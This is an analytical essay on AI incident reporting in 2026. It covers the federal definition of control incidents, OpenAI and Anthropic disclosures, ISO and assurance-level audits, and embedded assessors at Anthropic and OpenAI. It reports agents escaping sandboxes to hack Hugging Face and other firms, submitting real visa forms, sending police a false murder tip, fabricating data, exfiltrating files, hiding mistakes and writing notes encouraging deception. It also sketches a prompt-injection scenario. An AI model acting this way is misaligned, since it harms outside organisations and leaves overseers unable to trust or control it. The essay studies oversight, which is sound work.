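Legal protection for companies that report incidents is probably best tried on near-misses, because these usually leave no victim who could lose a claim. GovAI seems right to prefer pilot schemes, since nobody knows how much more companies would disclose in return for protection.

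### Systems that fall outside these laws

All of these rules focus on developers of the largest models. Matias and Zhang argue that computing power is the wrong criterion for AI agents, and that regulators should consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls.

Their most worrying example is a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the models' developers might never find out, because people can run downloaded models without the developer seeing how they use them. Under the state laws, nobody would have to report the worm unless the model exceeded the computing threshold. California and Illinois merely encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller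 models.

Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run agents, and to include independent reports that do not rely on the developer. This would cover far more of what people use. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained environments.

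It would also be harder to run, because a small business may keep no useful logs and may not know which model its software uses. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, can give models an incentive to mislead the people investigating them. Asking an agent what went wrong is therefore unreliable, though many small businesses would probably do it.

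The states have the beginnings of an independent reporting channel. The portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts confidential reports from the public as well as developers, and the New York and Illinois laws require something similar. But officials are required to review only the developers' reports and may ignore the rest. The channels also cover only critical safety incidents, so if Hugging Face had reported the attack through California's portal, it could have received the same answer, that the attack did not meet the threshold.

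## The US definition of a control incident, and companies' own reports

No US law clearly required OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In mid-October 2026, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance that covers such cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out how companies should prevent, handle and report incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), it is the government's most detailed advice on securing the isolated environments, or sandboxes, in which companies test agents. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because the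 US government now prefers that term.

### What makes an incident a control incident

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take a significant uninstructed action that compromises a policy, control or security measure the operator uses to define the task or keep it under human oversight. The policy can be implicit, and the incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing something, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed.

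If an agent tries to reach a forbidden website but the network blocks the attempt, that would probably be a near-miss, because the attempt created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. The AI Incident Database would probably leave it out, since nobody came close to being harmed.

Some incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are both control incidents and cybersecurity incidents. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent could cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm in a way its operator had forbidden.

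A few days later, the NSA (2026) defined control incidents more loosely in its press release, as significant actions with real-world impacts that go beyond what the user intended. An agent that falsified its own test records, for example, might have no real-world impact, so it could count under the guidance but not under the press release. An agent tricked by an attacker would be acting against its user's intent, so the reverse could be true. The guidance is more carefully worded and presumably takes priority.

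### The 20 visa applications

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer recounts. It filed 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department processed none of them and said the episode had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

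This looks like a control incident, as Hoefer also concludes. Nobody told the model to use the live website, and no adversary was involved. Anthropic meant the task to stay in a practice environment, and the model left it. An implicit limit is enough, even if Anthropic never wrote down a rule against using the real form.

The word "significant" leaves the most room for argument. It seems better to judge significance partly by the limit the agent crossed, because the outcome depended on which form it happened to be practising on. Here the result was twenty incomplete forms that nobody processed, which might seem trivial, but a model that responds to a broken test by using the real version could do much more damage if the form authorised a bank transfer.

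It is less clear whether this was also a cybersecurity incident. Hoefer points out that nobody hacked the model and this wasn't a conventional intrusion. But NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of acceptable use policies, and a government website might well forbid a machine from filing test applications.

Other schemes would treat the case differently. The OECD would probably call it a hazard, since it seems to have harmed nobody, and the state laws would not require a report. It is also unclear under the federal definition whether the case counts as one incident, two or 20.

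### The same applications after a prompt injection

Suppose instead that the practice form loads properly, but someone has hidden an instruction in it for any AI agent to submit the form on the live website. The model follows the instruction, and the State Department receives the same 20 applications. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is an attack called prompt injection. Because an adversary directed the action, NIST, NSA and CISA would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

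The distinction is useful because the two cases need different fixes. After the injection, the developer would need to stop its agents from obeying text written by strangers. No stranger was involved in the real case, so the developer needs to find out why the model responded to a broken page by using the real one.

But telling the two cases apart requires evidence of what the agent read. A company that kept only a record of the submitted forms could not do so, and it might also prefer to blame an attacker.

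Agents that influence each other are harder to classify. Hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board. If a message from another agent counted as an instruction from an adversarial source, much of the attack might fall outside the definition. The agencies can't have intended that, since they wrote the guidance partly in response to incidents like this one, and their definition allows for several agents in one incident. They presumably mean adversaries outside the operator's own systems, but it would help if the guidance said so.

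### Ten practices in five stages

NIST, NSA and CISA divide their advice into ten practices across five stages. The table's last column suggests how each stage might have applied to the visa applications.

| Stage | Practices | In the visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls; 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond | Block every website that the test does not need |
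| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and secure the monitors | Notice the first application in May |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity | Save a record of what the model read and did, and stop the test |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Confirm that the model can no longer reach the live form |
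| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell the State Department, the three agencies and the public |

Many of the technical controls are ordinary security measures, such as giving an agent access only to what it needs and sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway. Others respond to how agents behave. Companies should limit communication between agents to intended channels, and look for places where agents could copy a model's weights or leave notes, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. Companies should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

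According to Hoefer's summary, the advice on evidence is to preserve it, keep logs that resist tampering, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write a report afterwards. Tamper-resistant logs might have settled METR's doubts about whether agents had edited their message board.

The agencies also want senior executives who know the risks to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test run that had triggered a security alert. An executive might have made the same decision, but would have had the authority to delay the work.

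Monitoring may be harder to change. Johnson reports that the guidance cautions against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost exactly that, because there is too much data for people to read. METR's investigators had the same problem at OpenAI. More realistic advice would probably be to have people check samples and the most serious alerts, and to use simple technical limits that work even if monitoring misses a problem.

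The guidance also recommends independent external auditors. Critics cited by Johnson argue that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms. Those firms probably know more about tracing an intruder through a network. But METR made its main correction, about why the agents attacked, by studying the agents' reasoning, which most incident-response firms have presumably had little reason to do. An investigation of a large incident could use both kinds of organisation.

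Reporting to the agencies is voluntary, but the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. It isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand.

### No common severity score

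The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. They leave a common severity score to future work, although an incident's severity may determine which of the practices apply.

Without a common score, two companies could rate the same event very differently. A company that scored incidents by harm would put the visa applications near the bottom of its scale, while one that scored them by how far the agent exceeded its limits might put them near the middle. The agencies mention both the agent's actions and their impact as factors but don't say how much weight each should get.

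A common score wouldn't guarantee agreement either. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot, two reviewers who followed the same instructions agreed only weakly about the severity of harm. Reviewers might agree more about control incidents if they used a scale based on factual questions, such as whether an agent reached an outside system, disabled a safeguard or altered a log.

More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report and lists areas for future work, including collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and updating NIST's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

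### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing accounts of their models' misbehaviour before the federal definition appeared, and each uses its own term for what it reports.

OpenAI reports "misalignment", which Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, explains as goals or actions that diverge from human intentions and values. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months, all involving systems still in development. Among other things, agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from their human supervisors. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself encouraging deception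 in the summaries it used to continue a long task.

Only some of this would count as a control incident. Moving files onto the public internet without permission probably would. Hiding mistakes might, if it weakened human oversight. Made-up data usually wouldn't, because a model can invent a figure without crossing any limit on its task. OpenAI's broader category is useful because it includes behavior worth knowing about before a model gets around a control, such as encouraging its own later deception.

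Anthropic's category is "unintended actions". Its 9 October report described the visa applications, a false tip to the police, models that exploited flaws in outside servers, and models that got around restrictions to reach data offered only for a fee. It had published a separate report, which Fischer and Presta call comprehensive, on its models' break-ins at outside organisations. "Unintended" refers to the company's intentions and implies nothing about the model's goals, so the category can include cases where the instructions were at fault.

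The police tip was partly such a case. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave none.

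This was probably a control incident, made more likely by a list of prohibitions that left out something important. One could argue that Anthropic instructed the behavior, since it had asked the model to make up its own tasks. But "implicit" policies count under the federal definition, and it's hard to imagine an operator who thinks the task includes lying to murder detectives.

Neither company's label indicates how serious an event was. OpenAI called the behaviour in its six reports "unexpected or concerning", which could describe an invented statistic or an attack on another company. Its framework has headings for which examples it will report, how disclosure works and what each report will include, but none for severity. Readers have to judge severity from the descriptions, so they depend on the companies to provide enough detail.

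OpenAI publishes a separate report for each behaviour and plans to keep tracking misalignment regularly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). If it keeps to one format, outsiders can more easily compare cases over time. Anthropic grouped several incidents into one report and, for the police tip, quoted part of the instructions and the message itself. The quotations were more helpful than a general description because other developers can check whether their own instructions have the same gap. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face left out the exact prompt.

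Both companies still choose what to publish. When OpenAI released its framework, it argued that decisions about AI's progress should rest on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine. The six reports only partly meet that standard, because outsiders can read OpenAI's account of each case but can't see the cases it left out.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process at OpenAI for reporting safety issues internally. The process could matter as much as the public reports, because OpenAI staff had seen early signs of the Hugging Face attack without recognising their importance.

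Anthropic responded to its own incidents more drastically than its wording suggested. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This closely matches the federal advice to verify containment before agents resume work. But tests without internet access are less realistic, so they may miss behaviour that appears only when a model can reach real websites.

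### Three delays

An organisation affected by an incident may have to wait for the developer to detect the incident and then notify them. Only the false police tip has public dates for both the detection and the notification.

| Case | From event to detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | About ten weeks | At most about two and a half weeks |
| Australian Medicare portal | Not given | A month |
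| Google's Gemini in an outside test | Not given | Not given; nearly two months before the public learned |

The model submitted the Philadelphia tip on 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, at least 75 days after the model sent it. The police criticised the company for the delay, which they put at two months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

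At least three-quarters of that delay passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. Even a very short legal deadline would have made little difference, because it would have run only from late September. Better monitoring would have helped more. The delay did little damage because the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. If they had followed it up, they could have spent ten weeks on a false lead before anyone at Anthropic knew to warn them.

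In Australia, the known delay came after OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the government, according to Fischer and Presta, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

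A short first notice, sent to someone responsible for security and corrected later if necessary, would have been better than a complete account a month later. The operator of a breached website needs to know quickly that there was an intruder and what the intruder reached, so that it can change passwords and check its records. One reason to wait is that early accounts can be wrong, and most people misunderstood why the agents had attacked Hugging Face until METR published its findings. But an operator can respond to a breach without knowing an agent's motives. A legal deadline could have forced an early notice, though only if the breach had met the law's definition of an incident.

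Google's case is harder to measure. Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Fischer and Presta don't say when Google or the three companies found out. Google may have told the companies privately much earlier, in which case the delay would matter less.

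Because an outside lab ran the test, it is also less clear who should have given notice. The lab may have had the best records, but Google made the model and probably understood its behaviour better. The federal guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so it applies to both. NIST says it still needs to clarify how responsibilities are divided between developers, deployers and users. Until it does, a contract for outside testing should probably name who must contact anyone the model harms, or each party may assume the other has done it.

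These three cases probably make detection look faster than it usually is, because they include only incidents that someone eventually found, and the delay is still growing for any that remain undiscovered. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

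## Audit standards, assurance levels and embedded assessors

An auditor with access to a company's records can look for failures the company left out of its public reports. The value of the audit depends on what the auditor checks and how much the company lets them see and publish.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The most established form of AI audit is certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI.

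A company first decides which of its products and teams the system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it. The company then assesses the risks from its AI, decides what to do about each one, and separately assesses how its systems could affect individuals and society. The standard also lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and what to tell users, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. It must then audit itself regularly and correct the faults it finds.

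ISO publishes the standard but does not issue certificates, so a company that wants one hires a certification firm. The firm's auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow the procedures. The company must deal with any serious failures before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years with a smaller audit each year.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for particular services, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. A certificate for a commercial service does not have to cover the researchers who test unreleased models, and those tests produced many of the incidents of 2026.

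Even for the products it covers, the standard has no maximum error rate and no test a model must pass. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. In principle, the maker of the hospital dosing software could notice that the software might confuse pounds with kilograms, judge the risk acceptable, record that decision properly and still earn a certificate. An auditor might object, but the standard doesn't define a safe dose.

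Anthropic announced its certificate 18 months before one of its models sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The company may still have deserved the certificate, because well-managed companies have incidents too. The certificate is evidence that someone at the company is responsible for investigating such failures, which is useful to a hospital choosing between suppliers. But it is very weak evidence about how a model will behave.

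AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing the product. Its creator, the AI Underwriting Company, combines a review of a firm's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data. Firms that pass can buy insurance against losses their agents cause.

The insurance gives the standard's creator a reason to be strict, because an insurer that certifies unreliable agents will have to pay more claims. But the creator also has a reason to be lenient, since every firm that passes is a potential customer. Insurance works best for fairly common losses of limited size, such as those caused by a customer service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't. It is less suited to an unreleased model that attacks another company, or to a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

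### Four levels of assurance

An ISO certificate and a long investigation inside a company might both be called audits, but they justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit. At the lowest level, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, verification is continuous and would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

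| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still assumes | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system, for a limited time | That much of the company's information is accurate and complete | How that system behaves |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including on the company's practices | Less, because the auditor checks more of the company's statements | How well the company manages risk overall |
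| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little, though serious deception remains possible | The same, with more confidence |
| AAL-4 | The same, continuously | Least of all | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

Suppose a company claims it monitors all the AI agents its staff use. For AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor on examples the company supplies. For AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and read internal records, and discover that one team had switched the monitor off. For AAL-3, the auditor would look for gaps across the whole company without relying on its list of teams. For AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that the company could not be running unmonitored agents on computers it had never mentioned.

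Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-1 the best of existing practice in January 2026. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Ruling out deception is technically difficult because it means proving a negative. The auditor would need records that nobody could have altered, proof that the model under test is the one in use, and a way to account for all the company's computers. METR could not be certain that agents at OpenAI hadn't edited their message board, even though the company was cooperating. Secrecy makes this harder, because a company may refuse to show outsiders the material that would settle the question. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI model analyse such material and report only a summary, but the auditor would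 then have to trust the model. METR's investigators had to correct several mistakes by the model that read OpenAI's transcripts for them.

The organisational problem is that auditing a whole company continuously takes many more qualified people than now do this work.

The proposal also says that auditors should examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This is much stricter than a three-year certificate, and it suits AI products because they can change within a week.

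### Why assessors moved inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model could also do harm inside the company before release. The risk depends partly on things that testing a model can't measure, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, would benefit from wider use of embedded evaluators. But its argument seems right, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.

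Companies had already tried short periods of deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In March a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

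After the summer's incidents, signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have interpreted the pledge rather differently.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models do what their developers intend).

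METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR may tell the public what kind of information it had to remove and whether it thinks the removal was justified, but it may not reveal the information itself.

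These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. However, readers might never have learned of a blocked review, so Anthropic's restraint with a published one is weak evidence of how it would have treated a harsher one.

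Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing resident examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work quite well, but Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though it gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

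### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with a limited task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research has the broadest embedded assessment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

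METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed, and can choose its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also quotes OpenAI as saying that it and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. It gets a few models, selected tests, many transcripts and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce can request more access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This rule is useful and easy to follow, and every assessor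 could copy it.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they compute an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment, and that seems fair. The work could make the models safer without giving outsiders much more reason to trust the company.

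Critics focused on access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees who have the most to report. For example, an engineer who noticed a strange message board in May and thought managers had dismissed it too quickly could not, without advance approval, discuss it in substance with Apollo unless OpenAI knew.

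Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. There is a reasonable case for checking casual remarks before publishing them as facts. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. It also said that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

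### Who can block, edit or delay a report

The terms differ in what they let each company do to a finding it dislikes.

| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | What can it remove? | Can it ask for a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October | Yes | Anything | Not stated, but a veto would allow it |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November | Not stated | Any non-public information | Not stated |
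| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | No | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Not stated |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Assessors publish independently | Confidential information | Yes |
| Transluce's added restriction at OpenAI | Yes, for results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes |

A right to remove all non-public information covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. At OpenAI, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo says OpenAI can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could usually find a commercial reason. The right to say that a redaction mattered is therefore important, because it lets readers distinguish a conclusion whose evidence was redacted from one that never had much evidence.

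Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is more serious than an ordinary redaction because it would have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions, so assessors can appeal to someone other than the managers they are assessing, though still within OpenAI.

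Delays can be justified too. If an assessor finds a way around a company's monitors, the company needs time to fix the weakness before anyone publishes the details. But open-ended delays are harmful, because a finding about one model may be of little use once its successor is out.

### Where these arrangements fall on the scale

METR's new access at Anthropic is probably the closest to AAL-2. METR can check the company's statements against internal tools and ordinary conversations, and it examines incidents and practices as well as models. The access is narrower than AAL-2 requires, because METR specialises in what AI systems might do on their own. SecureBio and Accenture cover other risks, but nobody has announced a single overall judgement of the company.

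Apollo's work at OpenAI probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It follows models from training to internal use, which goes well beyond testing a finished product, but OpenAI controls most of the contact with staff. METR's work there is deep but covers a single training run, so it is nearer to AAL-1. Transluce's pilot is AAL-1 because it lasts six weeks and examines material OpenAI has selected. Goodfire's project doesn't really belong on the scale, as its main purpose is to help the company.

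None of them comes near AAL-3. All the assessors depend on the company to tell them what exists, so a developer could probably hide a model from them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The first major result of the deeper access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. It assessed whether AI was speeding up AI development, which could leave less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

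The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it came before Anthropic announced the new terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than it now claims. The study therefore does not test employee-like access under the new rules. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

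Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

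The score recently rose 1.9 times as fast as it had before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but that covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis. Other reasonable analytical choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

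It is fairly clear that progress at Anthropic sped up, but much less clear that it doubled. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, many of which the models have nearly mastered, and may not reflect messier work.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would be progressing at around 1.2 times its old rate rather than 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Much of the evidence for the 80% figure is missing from the public report.

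### A risk report that said "not yet"

In August, Anthropic had published its own account of how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

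The public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97. But readers would probably have imagined a figure closer to 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders would find this kind of problem hard to spot because nothing in the public sentence was obviously false.

The difference also affected a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

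METR had already objected in May, when it found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected the company to revise the public text (METR, 2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for repeatedly inviting a reviewer that criticises it. The reviews also show that a company can reach a defensible conclusion through an inadequate argument, which a pass-or-fail grade would hide.

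### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about research speed, saying it was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted items include important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

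Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how one company doubled its rate of progress would help its competitors do the same, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic. But readers cannot check METR's central judgement, and METR acknowledged that they have to rely on it more than is ideal. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

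Anthropic also withdrew one planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR lacked the legal mandate that would have let it insist on the check, so it could only tell the public that the check had been cancelled.

The amount of redaction seems to depend on the subject. Anthropic removed nothing from the misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although the review was fairly light and relied only on the company's own report. In the exercise with four companies that spring, METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed except where noted. Companies have a weaker excuse for withholding evidence that a model misbehaves, because it may embarrass them but competitors can't learn much from it about building a better model.

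### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Certification creates this incentive because the company chooses and pays its auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects their honesty. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it is unclear which one mattered most. Re-checking would also be harder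 for AI, because a model's tendency to deceive is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney.

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from the companies for this work. Donors can fund much of it. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and the $400,000 of computing credits it used at OpenAI is less than 1% of that.

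But METR still needs the companies' permission, and it noted that even criticising redactions could affect its future access. A competent regulator with enough auditors could remove the dependence on both fees and invitations by assigning the auditors and guaranteeing their access.

Job offers also link evaluators to the companies they assess. One member of METR's team had received an offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. Apollo has a milder conflict, because it has helped OpenAI test methods for preventing scheming and will now assess models that may have been trained with those methods.

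Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and waiting periods. Standard terms are further from being adopted, since even the four assessors at OpenAI work under different terms.

### Too few auditors

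METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, reviews risk reports, tests models before release and investigates incidents. A systematic mistake by METR could affect what the public believes about two of the leading developers at once.

Its study of research speed took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year, to answer one main question. A full audit of a company might involve 20 questions of that size. Auditing five companies this way would take more than 50 person-years, and much of the work would soon need repeating.

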